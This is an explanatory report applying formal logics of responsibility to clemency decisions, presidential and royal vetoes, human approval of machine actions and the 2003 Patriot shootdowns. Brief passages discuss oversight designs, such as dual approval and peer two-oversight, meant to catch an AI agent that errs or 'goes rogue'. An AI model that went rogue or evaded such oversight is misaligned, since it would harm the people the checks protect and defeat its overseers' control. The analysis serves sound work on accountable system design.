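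Shi's own definition replaces the plan with an ability that lasts along the whole path, but this condition alone would be too broad. In Denied, Governor Bullock never loses the ability to leave Beach in prison, so he would have seen to an imprisonment that he was publicly trying to end. The second condition excludes him because it requires that the agent removed the last alternative. Shi and Naumov maintain the criticism of both older definitions in *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes* (2025).

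The combined definition has its own drawback. It implies that nobody sees to the release, whereas most people would say that a governor who signs the order frees the prisoner. Under Shi's definition, the governor counts as doing so only if the tree starts when the recommendation reaches the governor's desk.

### Reversing the order

Suppose that the Governor decides first and the Board considers only the petitions he supports. The table compares the two orders for each combination of views, including the view of someone who never gets to decide:

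| Board's view | Governor's view | Responsibility if the Board decides first | Responsibility if the Governor decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| against | against | Board: seeing to it | Governor: seeing to it |
| against | in favour | Board: seeing to it | Board: both forms |
| in favour | against | Governor: both forms | Governor: seeing to it |
| in favour | in favour | both: counterfactual | both: counterfactual |

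The verdicts on release, in the last row, stay the same. Whoever refuses sees to it that the prisoner stays imprisoned, whether they decide first or second. If they decide second, they are also counterfactually responsible, because the other party has already approved and a "yes" would have freed the prisoner.

The second row matches the 2014 dispute. If Bullock had been able to approve first, the Board would have been counterfactually responsible for leaving Beach in prison. Under the guarantee reading, his letter did not make the Board responsible, because he could still have changed his mind. Under the fixed-choice reading, which holds the other person's behaviour fixed, the letter is evidence that a recommendation would have freed Beach, so the Board could have prevented his continued imprisonment.

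### A bill and a third agent

On 4 December 2014 a bill in the Montana House of Representatives proposed to let the Governor grant clemency whatever the Board decided. Shi adds the Legislature's decision to the root of the tree:

```
Legislature ── reject ─> Board ── deny ──────> Denied (in prison)
     │                     └───── recommend ─> Governor ── decline ─> Declined (in prison)
     │                                             └────── grant ───> Released
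     │
     └──────── pass ───> Governor ── decline ─> Declined alone (in prison)
                             └────── grant ───> Released alone
```

If the Legislature rejects the bill and the Board denies the petition, nobody is responsible in either form for Beach's staying in prison. The Board removed the last chance of release, but it could not have guaranteed imprisonment from the root, because the Legislature might have passed the bill. No single agent could have guaranteed release either. The Legislature and the Board each needed the Governor to grant clemency, and the Governor could not grant it unless the Legislature passed the bill or the Board approved the petition.

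Such a gap cannot arise with two agents. Shi proves that in every two-agent tree, if a statement is true in an outcome but not in all outcomes, someone is responsible for it in at least one of the two forms. The proof starts with the agent who removed the last alternative. If this agent could guarantee the result at every point on the path, the agent saw to it. Otherwise, at some point this agent could not guarantee the result, which in a two-agent tree means that the other agent had a strategy to prevent it. The other agent is therefore counterfactually responsible.

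The last step fails with three agents, because preventing the result may take two of them. Shi notes that it also fails with only two agents if they have imperfect information, so the theorem does not cover two approvers who decide without seeing each other's decisions.

The gap also depends on how far back the modeller begins. The panel denied Beach's application six months before the bill appeared, so Shi's tree fits a later petition better. But the Legislature could in principle have changed the law earlier, and a modeller could put that choice at the root of the June case too. The Board would then no longer be responsible for seeing to Beach's imprisonment, even though its actions were the same.

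### Responsibility for the gap

Even when nobody is responsible for an outcome, someone may be responsible for that gap in responsibility. The Legislature could have prevented the gap by passing the bill. Beach would then have gone free, or the Governor would have been responsible for his staying in prison. The Board could also have prevented the gap by recommending clemency and leaving the decision to the Governor. Both are therefore counterfactually responsible for the gap, and this restores some of the Board's responsibility for its denial.

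If nobody is responsible for a gap, Shi calls the result a second-order gap, and higher orders follow the same pattern. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives an everyday example. If a conference reviewer fails to review an assigned paper, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody assigned the paper, the committee's chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, there is a second-order gap.

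Shi proves that these gaps disappear at a high enough order if the original statement could have been false. As long as a gap remains, some agent could have avoided it in at least one of its outcomes, so that outcome drops out at the next order. A tree with N outcomes therefore has no gap of order N − 1 or higher. The Montana tree has five outcomes, so its gap must be gone by the fourth order, and it is already gone at the second.

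However, no fixed order is enough for every tree. Shi constructs a tree with a gap of any chosen order from two parallel chains of decisions. One agent sends a request down one of the chains, and the desired result occurs only if everyone in that chain says yes. The first person in the chain can block the result when the request arrives, but could not have guaranteed at the root that it would fail, because the request might have gone down the other chain. With two or more people in each chain, an early refusal leaves nobody responsible in the ordinary sense.

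Jiang and Naumov find a much lower limit when each agent acts only once and in a fixed sequence. With n agents, no gap of order n remains, provided that some combination of actions avoids the harm. Ten orders are therefore enough for ten people who each say yes or no, whereas Shi's general theorem gives a limit of 1,023. A tenth-order verdict would still be hard to use in an inquiry, because someone would be responsible for the fact that no one is responsible at any of the nine lower orders.

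Jiang and Naumov present higher-order responsibility as an alternative to group responsibility, which can lead members of a group to blame one another. In their example, each of three factories decides in turn whether to dump 20 kilograms of pollutant into a river where 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. The first refrains and the other two dump. The smallest group that could have saved the fish consists of the second and third factories, but only the second is responsible for the gap, because if it had refrained, the third would have been responsible for any deaths. In the Montana tree, however, the Legislature and the Board are both responsible for the gap. Moving to a higher order can therefore bring back the diffusion of responsibility it was meant to avoid.

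### When no order closes the gap

In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) apply a purely counterfactual definition to a version of the clemency case in which the state will execute the prisoner unless both the board and the governor support clemency. Both refuse, and a DNA test later shows he was innocent.

If the board and the governor decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the prisoner lives, so nobody is responsible for the execution, whichever of them refused. If the board decides first and approves clemency, the governor is responsible if he refuses it. But if the board refuses, nobody is responsible, because the board could not have guaranteed the governor's support and the governor can no longer save the prisoner. Reversing the order exchanges their roles. Deciding in sequence leaves fewer cases in which nobody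 is responsible, but neither order eliminates them.

This does not contradict Shi's theorem for two agents, which also counts seeing-to-it responsibility. Under Shi's definition, a board that refuses first has seen to the execution. The board is also second-order responsible under the counterfactual definition alone, because if it had supported clemency, either the prisoner would have lived or the governor would have been responsible for the execution.

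In another example by Jiang and Naumov, choosing in the right order does remove the responsibility gap. Ann, Bob and Charles are a salsa team, and each has a red, a white and a blue costume. The rules require a woman and a man to wear the same colour at the opening ceremony. The three forget to coordinate, appear in different colours and face disqualification. If they choose at the same time, none of them can guarantee a match, so nobody is responsible.

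| Order of choice | Responsible for the disqualification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| all at once | nobody | gap |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles | diffusion |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles | diffusion |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann | neither |

When Ann chooses first, each of the men can match her, so both are responsible if neither does. When she chooses last, she can always match one of them, whereas the men cannot guarantee a match. This second order works because Ann has both the information and the power to prevent the failure. Checking whether a given order leaves responsibility gaps becomes computationally hard as the number of agents grows.

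Having people decide in sequence can't remove diffusion of responsibility that already exists when they all decide at once. If two people can each prevent the harm whatever the others do, each can still prevent it when they take turns.

### Double approval of a machine's actions

Suppose that a machine at a waterworks proposes closing the main valve, and that it may do so only if a shift engineer and then a safety officer approve. At the start, before the machine makes its proposal, these formulas are true:

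⟨⟨engineer⟩⟩G¬closed

⟨⟨officer⟩⟩G¬closed

Each approver can make sure that the valve stays open. But ⟨⟨engineer⟩⟩F closed and ⟨⟨officer⟩⟩F closed are both false, since neither can make sure that it closes at some point. Even together they cannot do so unless the machine proposes it. A third approver could also prevent a harmful closure, but a useful closure would then need that person's agreement too.

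If closing the valve cuts off a hospital, the machine and both approvers are counterfactually responsible. Suppose instead that the water is contaminated, the machine proposes closing the valve, and the engineer refuses. Contaminated water reaches people's homes, but nobody is counterfactually responsible, because the machine could not close the valve alone, the engineer could not guarantee the officer's approval, and the officer never received the request.

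An inquiry that asks only who "could have prevented" the harm would give the engineer a reason to refuse everything. The engineer might be responsible for a harmful closure after approving it, but could never be responsible for a harmful failure to close the valve after refusing. The officer, who decides second, can be responsible for either. If only one of them has the expertise to weigh both dangers, that person should decide last.

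Counting seeing-to-it responsibility corrects this imbalance in a simple chain, because whoever refuses has seen to it that the valve stays open. This fails if someone can bypass that person. If a supervisor could have waived the engineer's approval but did not, the engineer could not have guaranteed from the start that the valve would stay open, so the engineer's refusal leaves the same gap as the Board's denial after the Legislature rejects the bill. The same happens when a dispatcher can send the request to either of two pairs of approvers, as in Shi's parallel chains. Systems with waivers or several approval routes therefore need to record who chose the route, since that person may be responsible for the gap.

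Montana chose to let the Governor decide alone. The bill passed 88–12 in the House and 50–0 in the Senate, Montana Public Radio reported, and took effect on 1 October 2015. Beach applied again, the Board forwarded his application as the law now required, and Bullock freed him that November. The Montana Board of Pardons and Parole's *Executive Clemency* describes the Governor's decision as final and binding. Tabish reports in *Bullock Still Has Only Approved 1 of 40 Clemency Requests* that the Board had forwarded 22 of the first 40 applications under the new law and that Bullock had denied three. In Shi's tree, the Governor is responsible for such denials in both forms.

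The new law removed the Board's power to stop a corrupt or partial Governor from granting clemency. A summary by the Montana Legislature (2015) describes a narrower safeguard, which bars the Governor from deciding on applications from relatives or from people who have worked in the Governor's office during the current term. A waterworks could similarly let the safety officer close the valve alone in an emergency, except when that would cut off a hospital.

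For some actions, it is acceptable that no single person can secure a "yes". *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) models a nuclear launch that the President must authorise before officers agree to turn their keys. If the President authorises a launch and an officer refuses to turn the key, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the launch not taking place. Letting one person launch the missiles alone would close that gap, but it would also remove the protection of the second approval.

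## Presidential and royal vetoes: who answers for the result

In Montana before 2015, a refusal by either the Board or the Governor was final. The President of the United States can veto a bill, but Congress can override the veto. In the American colonies, nobody could override the King's veto. Naumov and Tao compare these arrangements in their work on diffusion of responsibility, and their results also apply to an operator who shares a decision with a machine.

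### A veto that Congress can override

```
Congress ── reject ─> Rejected (no law)
   └─────── pass ───> President ── sign ─> Signed (law)
                          └─────── veto ─> Congress ── override ───> Overridden (law)

└────── let it die ─> Dead (no law)
```

Suppose Congress passes a bill to fund AI research, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President and Congress are both counterfactually responsible for the bill's failure. The President could have made it law by signing it, and Congress could have done so by overriding the veto. Congress also had a strategy for making it law from the start, which was to pass the bill and override any veto.

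The table gives the verdicts for all four outcomes, using Shi's definition of seeing to it:

| Outcome | Counterfactually responsible | Responsible for seeing to it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Congress | Congress |
| Signed | Congress | nobody |
| Overridden | Congress | Congress |
| Dead | Congress and President | nobody |

Congress is counterfactually responsible for either result because it can secure either one from the root. The President is counterfactually responsible only when the bill dies, because signing it would have made it law. The formula ⟨⟨President⟩⟩G¬law is false even when the bill is on the President's desk, because the President cannot guarantee that Congress won't override a veto. Likewise, an operator whose supervisor can override every veto is counterfactually responsible when a useful action is blocked, but never when a harmful one goes ahead, even if the operator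 let it through and no override was needed.

On 8 January 2026, the House of Representatives upheld President Trump's vetoes of two bills, so neither became law (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Vetoes Survive Challenge Despite Republican Concerns*, 2026). Both bills had passed the House and Senate unanimously (CBS News, *House fails to override Trump's vetoes of 2 bills that passed unanimously*). The vote to override the veto of one bill, which concerned tribal land in the Everglades, was 236 to 188, well short of the required two thirds.

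Congress "could have" overridden these vetoes only if it counts as one agent. An override needs two thirds of both chambers, a threshold that AP describes as "rarely reached". If the House and the Senate are separate agents, the House could not have guaranteed an override, because the Senate might have refused. Only the President is then counterfactually responsible for the bills' failure. Responsibility is instead diffused for the laws that pass, since either chamber could have blocked them. A modeller makes the same kind of choice when representing a company or a team of operators as one agent.

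### A veto that nobody can override

Naumov and Tao describe two veto arrangements in the thirteen colonies. In Maryland, Rhode Island and Connecticut, the colonial Assembly passed a bill and the King could veto it. In the other ten, a Governor appointed by the King could also veto it, and both vetoes were absolute.

The tree for an Assembly and a King has the same shape as the one for clemency in Montana, so the verdicts are the same. For example, if a bill becomes law, the Assembly and the King are both counterfactually responsible. In the ten colonies with a Governor, three agents are responsible. Unlike the President, the King can guarantee from the start that there will be no law, so ⟨⟨King⟩⟩G¬law is true, but no single party can guarantee that there will be a law.

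Bills in the English Parliament needed royal assent under the same rule, but the last monarch to withhold it was Queen Anne in 1707. Monarchs continued to refuse assent to colonial laws, which is the first complaint against the King in the Declaration of Independence. Because the tree doesn't represent how likely anyone is to use a veto, every monarch since Anne is counterfactually responsible for every Act passed in their reign.

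The Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, created no national executive, so Congress decided alone. In the table, a "dictator" is an agent who can secure every possible decision from the root, whatever the others do:

| Rules | Veto | When two or more are responsible | Dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | President's, can be overridden | when an override fails | Congress |
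| Articles of Confederation | none | never | Congress |
| Three colonies | King's, absolute | when a bill becomes law | nobody |
| Ten colonies | Governor's and King's, both absolute | when a bill becomes law | nobody |

### Elected dictatorships

The word "dictator" here refers only to control over the decision in the model. An agent can also become a dictator partway through, by reaching a point from which they can secure every possible decision. Naumov and Tao call a decision procedure an elected dictatorship if every path passes through a point at which someone is a dictator. Their hypothetical example begins after the Assembly has passed a bill:

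```
Assembly ── to Governor ─> Governor ── back to Assembly ─> Assembly: law or no law
   │                           └────── on to King ───────> King: law or no law
   └─────── to King ─────────────────────────────────────> King: law or no law
```

No agent is a dictator at the root, because the Assembly cannot be sure of getting the bill back and the King cannot be sure of receiving it. Whoever receives the bill last decides alone. Only that agent is counterfactually responsible, since the others could not guarantee that agent's decision.

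Naumov and Tao prove two theorems about procedures in which agents take turns and see all earlier moves:

1. Any procedure without diffusion of responsibility is an elected dictatorship.
2. Any procedure with only two agents and without diffusion has a dictator at the root.

The converses are false. Under the Constitution, Congress is a dictator at the root, so the procedure is also an elected dictatorship, yet two agents are responsible after a failed override. Naumov and Tao say in their introduction that this procedure is not an elected dictatorship, but after defining the term they note that the procedure meets the definition.

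The first theorem does not extend to simultaneous choices. If three people vote by paper ballot and the majority wins, no voter can guarantee either result. There is no diffusion of responsibility and no dictator, but only because no voter is counterfactually responsible for the result.

Naumov and Tao also have a companion result for simultaneous choices, which Jiang and Naumov summarise. If a decision takes several steps, everyone chooses at the same time in each step, and everyone knows what happened in the earlier steps, then the procedures without a responsibility gap are exactly the elected dictatorships. Elected dictatorships have no gap because an agent who could have secured either decision could have prevented the one that was made. The result concerns gaps for both decisions, "yes" and "no". If only harm counts, a procedure can be free of gaps without any dictator. Jiang and Naumov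 give the example of two factories that kill the fish in a river only if both pollute it. Each could have saved the fish, so both are responsible if the fish die, although neither could have guaranteed that they would.

Turn-taking is the special case of this setting in which only one agent has a real choice at each step. A turn-taking procedure without diffusion therefore also has no gaps.

### Shrinking the tree

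The proof of the first theorem replaces each tree with the smallest one that gives the agents the same powers. The tool for this is bisimulation, a matching between the points of two trees. A point may have several partners, and several moves in a row by one agent may correspond to a single move. The matching has to meet three conditions:

1. Matched outcomes carry the same decision.
2. If an agent can move the process from one point to another without anyone else choosing in between, the same agent can do so between matching points in the other tree. This holds in both directions.
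3. If two points match, every point on the path to the first has a partner on the path to the second.

Naumov and Tao prove that every agent has the same strategic abilities at matched points, so these points have the same dictators. Matched outcomes have the same responsible agents. If every point in each tree has a match in the other, one tree allows diffusion exactly when the other does, and the same holds for being an elected dictatorship.

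In the smallest tree, no agent chooses twice in a row, because the two choices can be merged into one. Every fork has at least two branches, and no two branches of a fork end immediately in the same decision.

Suppose the smallest tree allows no diffusion, but agent a can end the process early with "no". Further down another branch, a different agent b makes the last choice between "yes" and "no". If b chooses "yes", both are responsible, because a could have ended the process with "no" and b could have chosen "no". This is diffusion, which contradicts the assumption. So there are no early exits, and every path ends with a fork at which someone chooses between decisions.

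A similar argument shows that every last fork offers all possible decisions. If part of the tree could not produce a "yes", the agent who could have steered the process there would share responsibility for a "yes" elsewhere with the agent who finally chose it. The agent who chooses at a last fork can therefore secure any decision and is a dictator at that point. This makes the smallest tree an elected dictatorship, and the original tree is one too because of the matching between them.

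The second theorem can be proved by treating the game as a race between the two agents to become a dictator first. In a finite game where two players take turns, see every move and can only win or lose, one player always has a winning strategy. The agent who has one in this race can secure any decision by first becoming a dictator, and so is a dictator from the root.

### One operator and one machine

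Suppose that an operator and a machine together decide whether to close a water valve. For a yes-or-no decision like this one, the fact about winning strategies gives a more exact result than the second theorem. Either the machine can make sure that the valve closes, or the operator can make sure that it stays open. In the same way, either the machine can make sure that it stays open, or the operator can make sure that it closes. If neither controls both results, only two cases remain:

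- Both can keep the valve open, as under an approval right. Both are then counterfactually responsible for every closure.
- Both can close the valve, as with an emergency shutdown that either can trigger. Both are then counterfactually responsible whenever it stays open.

A designer who wants only the operator or only the machine to be responsible has to give that one control over both results. The machine can recommend closing the valve while the operator makes the decision, or the machine can act with no operator involved. A third option is an elected dictatorship, in which a dispatcher sends each case to the operator or the machine to decide alone. This also avoids diffusion, unless the operator is the dispatcher. Responsibility is then diffused again, because an operator who hands a case to the machine could have kept it and decided differently.

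A machine that is responsible in the model still cannot pay damages. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, legal and moral responsibility for an artificial agent should probably pass to its owners and manufacturers. Diffusion of responsibility between an operator and a machine would then become a dispute between the operator and a company.

The two theorems cover only procedures in which agents take turns, know all earlier moves and face no chance events. Many operators work under different conditions. They may see only part of what the machine has done, or press "stop" while it is already acting, and the stop may fail. *Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) shows how missing information can distort a verdict, using a tied 2017 council election in Northumberland, England, that was decided by drawing straws. The candidate who drew the short straw could have won by drawing the long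 one, and so would count as responsible for losing. Naumov rejects this conclusion and requires that the agent know which action prevents the outcome. When agents lack information, the companion result also changes, and the procedures without gaps no longer coincide with any one version of elected dictatorship that Naumov and Tao define.

### Shared responsibility as a defect or a safeguard

Naumov and Tao regard diffusion as generally undesirable because it can create a "circle of blame". When two self-driving cars collide, for example, the developers and owners of each can blame the other. Jiang and Naumov reject the view that having more people to blame means more accountability. They also mention the bystander effect, in which several people see something going wrong and each leaves it to the others to intervene. They rely on research in psychology and other fields for these claims about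 behaviour. The theorems show when two agents both have the power to prevent an outcome, but not whether sharing that power makes either of them less likely to use it.

Naumov has since helped develop the case for sharing responsibility. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) say that a procedure ensures "peer k-oversight" if at least k agents are counterfactually responsible for each harmful outcome. One-oversight means there is no responsibility gap. Two-oversight requires diffusion whenever harm occurs, and they recommend it as protection against an agent that makes mistakes or goes rogue. They compare it to separation of duty, the information security principle that different users must carry out the critical steps of a process.

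In one example, six factories share three lakes, with four factories on each lake. The factories take turns discharging one portion of pollutant, each into one of the two lakes it can reach. The fish in a lake die only if all four of its factories discharge into it. If a single AI agent directs all six factories, nobody else can correct its mistakes. If instead one agent directs the first three factories and another directs the last three, either agent can protect the fish. The first can send one portion to each lake. Only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so no lake receives more than three portions. The second agent can do the same, whatever the first has done. If fish die, both agents are responsible, because either could have prevented it alone.

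Mohsen and Naumov also give an efficient method for checking whether any division of control achieves k-oversight. It assigns each point in the process an "irrecoverability index", which in effect counts the avoidable wrong steps that still separate that point from harm. If the index is at least k at every starting point, k agents are enough for k-oversight. One agent controls all forks with index 1, another controls all forks with index 2, and so on. Harm then requires a wrong step at every level, so each agent can prevent it by refusing to take the wrong step at their own level. In the approval tree for the coding agent, the operator's fork has index 1 and the coding agent's fork has index 2, so the tree already provides two-oversight against a harmful deletion. If a program can delete the folder with nobody to stop it, its fork has an index of only 1.

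The bystander effect is a problem for this safeguard too, because two-oversight prevents harm only if at least one of the two agents uses the power to stop it. If the operator relies on the machine's caution and the machine's designers relied on the operator's, there is little protection. But removing one agent's power to prevent harm would be a poor remedy, because it would make blame easier to assign only by letting a single mistake cause the harm.

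With one operator and one machine, diffusion can also protect against only one kind of error. An approval right, as at the waterworks, guards against harmful closures but not against a failure to close. No other division of authority between two agents who take turns makes both responsible for every closure and every failure to close, because one of them can always secure some result from the start without ever giving the other the power to secure the opposite. A designer therefore has to decide which error needs the second safeguard. For future work, Mohsen and Naumov suggest requiring a larger number of responsible agents for more serious harms.

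Removing all diffusion between two agents also conflicts with what Naumov calls "distributed responsibility", the aim that every agent should be responsible in at least one outcome and so have a stake in the decision. By the second theorem, one of the two must be a dictator, who could have prevented any outcome and so is responsible for all of them. Without diffusion, the other is responsible for none. The President has a stake under the Constitution only because a failed override leaves two agents responsible.

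An inquiry that needs to hold a single agent responsible can do so without taking away anyone's power to prevent harm. Mohsen and Naumov use the older achievement definition of seeing to it, under which only the agent who removed the last chance of avoiding the harm is responsible. That agent is Congress in the case of the failed bill, and always the operator under an approval right, however little the operator knew when clicking "yes".

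## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: a veto without knowledge

Operators can have the power to stop a machine without knowing whether they should. American crews of the Patriot missile system were in this position during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot tracks incoming missiles and aircraft by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. Its interceptors destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people aboard the two jets. Both times, the system had reported an enemy missile.

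### What the crews could see and do

Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied both shootdowns for the Army, describes two Patriot firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the operator has an approval right, because the system fires only if the operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, the operator has a veto right, because the system fires unless the operator halts the launch. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

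The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait with a fault in its IFF ("identification friend or foe") equipment, which answers coded signals from friendly forces. Its crew did not know about the fault. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. These criteria were very broad because they covered missiles available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, received no reply to their IFF signal and launched an interceptor.

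The inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. According to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, three minutes passed between the computer's classification and the destruction of the aircraft. The two shorter figures may measure different parts of those three minutes, but the difference between them affects one of the verdicts below.

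The firing mode is also uncertain. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew "launched the missile", which suggests semi-automatic mode. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes the operating protocol during the war as "largely automatic". The British inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but the word refers to the battery's isolation, not its firing mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

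The operating mode is clearer in the F/A-18 case. Hawley reports that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found the F/A-18. Standby had in effect given the director an approval right, which he exercised without realising that he was approving a launch.

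### Two situations behind one symbol

A Patriot crew sees the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explains. If the computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the icon is the same as for a real missile. The simplest model of the crew's decision therefore has two starting states that the crew cannot tell apart, and two choices:

| | Crew allows the launch | Crew stops the launch |
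|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft | aircraft destroyed | nobody on the crew's side harmed |
| Enemy missile | nobody on the crew's side harmed | battery hit |

The table assumes that every interceptor hits its target and that every missile hits the battery unless the crew intercepts it. It also fits the F/A-18 shootdown if the first row includes a false track with a friendly aircraft nearby.

If the crew decides in time, the verdicts on it are the same whether it has a right of approval or a veto, as with the coding agent's permission requests. If time runs out first, the result is "stop" in semi-automatic mode and "allow" in automatic mode.

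The verdicts below are this report's own. They come from applying published definitions of responsibility to this table, and they don't appear in the inquiries or in the papers that supply the definitions.

### Uniform strategies and the poisoned cup

The best strategy would be to fire at missiles and spare aircraft, but it is not uniform, because it requires the crew to choose differently in two situations that look the same to them. Yazdanpanah and colleagues use a story about a poisoned cup to illustrate what uniform strategies can still achieve.

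Four community leaders, N, E, W and S, visit a king. N and E carry pills containing 1 and 3 grams of poison, and W and S carry pills containing 3 and 5 grams of an antidote that is itself poisonous. Each gram of one substance neutralises a gram of the other, and 4 grams of either are enough to kill. N and E first choose whether to drop their pills into the king's wine, and then W and S choose. Nobody sees what the others do. All four drop their pills, which leaves 4 grams of antidote in the cup, and the king dies.

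When W and S reach the cup, it contains 4 grams of poison, but for all they know it could contain 0, 1 or 3 grams. So they cannot follow the plan "W adds his pill only if the wine is deadly", but they can follow "W adds his pill and S keeps his", which is uniform because it doesn't depend on what is in the cup. In all four cases, this plan leaves at most 3 grams of either substance. W and S could therefore have saved the king without knowing whether anyone had poisoned him, and Yazdanpanah and colleagues count them as a responsible group.

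The plan "S adds his pill and W keeps his" is uniform too. It would have saved the king from the 4 grams of poison in the cup, but it would have killed him if the cup had contained 0 or 1 grams. Under Yazdanpanah and colleagues' definition, this lucky guess also counts as a way to save the king, because they test a strategy only from the states that actually occurred.

### When "always stop" is enough

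The Patriot crew has only two uniform strategies, "always allow" and "always stop". It seems natural that a crew unable to tell an aircraft from a missile could not have prevented the loss of the Tornado. But suppose the destruction of a friendly aircraft is the only harm in the formula:

⟨⟨crew⟩⟩G¬destroyed

This formula is true in both states, even if the crew may use only uniform strategies, because "always stop" prevents every friendly death and requires no information about the target. Like W and S, the crew had a strategy that worked whatever the hidden facts were, so it is counterfactually responsible for the loss. Ignorance does not excuse the crew when the harm is one-sided, meaning that only one of the crew's two possible errors can cause it.

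"Always stop" would also leave the battery defenceless. Two-sided harm includes the results of both errors:

⟨⟨crew⟩⟩G¬(destroyed ∨ hit)

The symbol ∨ means "or". If the strategy has to be uniform and work from both states, this formula is false, because "always allow" fails when the target is an aircraft and "always stop" fails when it is a missile. The crew now has an excuse, although its information and available actions have not changed.

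The war showed how serious the second error can be. According to Hawley, American Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. A rule of "always stop" would have saved the three airmen but let all nine missiles through. As it was, the attacking missiles caused no damage or loss of life among coalition forces, according to the Defense Science Board.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force adopted something close to "always stop". It withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved the engagement. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for such approval, and Hawley writes that the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the fight. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, but no more ballistic missiles arrived either, so the second error could not occur.

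US Central Command's investigation of the Tornado shootdown also implicitly treated a hit on the battery as a harm, since it accepted a self-defence argument. It concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

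However, adding the second harm does not excuse the crew under Yazdanpanah and colleagues' definition. The target was in fact an aircraft, so no missile was on its way, and the uniform strategy "always stop" avoids both harms from that state. The crew therefore remains responsible for not having guessed correctly, just as the lucky plan with S's pill counts as a way to save the king. Uniformity requires the crew to act the same way in both states, but for ignorance to be an excuse, the definition must also require the strategy to work in every state the crew considers possible.

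### Knowing how to prevent a harm

In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao (2018) add this stronger requirement to their earlier definition of blame. The group must have known how to prevent φ, meaning that it had a single joint action that would have prevented φ from every starting state it could not distinguish from the actual one. The group does not have to know that φ happened, so a murderer who never learns of the victim's death is still to blame for it.

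Their example has the same structure as the Patriot table. A self-driving truck with failed brakes approaches a junction, and a driver on the other road can slow down or accelerate. Slowing down avoids a collision if the truck is going fast, and accelerating avoids one if it is going slowly. The driver can't judge the truck's speed, slows down and hits it. One of her two actions would have prevented the collision, but she did not know which, so she is not to blame. A self-driving car that received the truck's exact speed by radio would be to blame for making the same choice.

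Applied to the Patriot crew, the definition gives these verdicts:

| What happened | To blame for "aircraft destroyed" | To blame for "battery hit" | To blame for "aircraft destroyed or battery hit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, crew allowed the launch | yes | did not happen | no |
| Missile, crew stopped the launch | did not happen | yes | no |

In the first row, the crew is to blame for "aircraft destroyed" but not for "aircraft destroyed or battery hit", even though the destruction of the aircraft makes both statements true and the crew knows that the first implies the second. Naumov and Tao's axiom "Blame for Known Cause" permits inferring blame only from a broader statement to a narrower one. If a group is to blame for a broad statement, and a narrower statement that the group knows to imply it is also true, then the group is to blame for the narrower one.

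The same oddity appears in the truck example when we describe the harm more narrowly. Suppose the truck was going slowly when the driver slowed down and hit it. She is to blame for "a collision with a slow truck" but not for "a collision". Accelerating would have prevented a collision with a slow truck whatever the truck's speed, because any collision that followed would have been with a fast truck. No court would accept this argument, since the driver had no reason to prefer hitting a fast truck.

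An investigator can therefore avoid the knowledge requirement by describing the harm narrowly enough. The Patriot crew's case is less artificial, because "a friendly aircraft destroyed" is an ordinary description of a serious harm. But with a separate formula for each harm, the crew would be to blame whichever error it made, so the formula should include every harm the operator's right is meant to balance. This battery's main role was to protect ground troops from missiles, so its formula would have to cover hits on those troops as well as on the battery itself.

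### Dominance and the option to wait

De Giacomo and colleagues derive an excuse by comparing strategies. Their basic notion, passive responsibility, uses the fixed-choice reading. It does not excuse the Patriot crew, because the target was an aircraft and stopping would have avoided both one-sided and two-sided harm.

The inexcusable form also requires that the alternative dominate the actual choice, meaning it is at least as good in every situation. If only the destruction of a friendly aircraft counts as harm, stopping dominates allowing because it always avoids that harm, so the crew has no excuse. If both harms count, allowing avoids harm when the target is a missile and stopping avoids it when the target is a friendly aircraft, so neither dominates and the crew has an excuse. These verdicts match Naumov and Tao's on the two-by-two table.

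The two definitions diverge when the crew can also wait. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Suppose that waiting still leaves enough time to destroy a real missile, and that the crew would launch unless the classification changed:

| Strategy | Aircraft, reclassified in time | Aircraft, not reclassified in time | Enemy missile |
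|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | aircraft destroyed | aircraft destroyed | no harm |
| Wait, then launch unless reclassified | no harm | aircraft destroyed | no harm |
| Never launch | no harm | no harm | battery hit |

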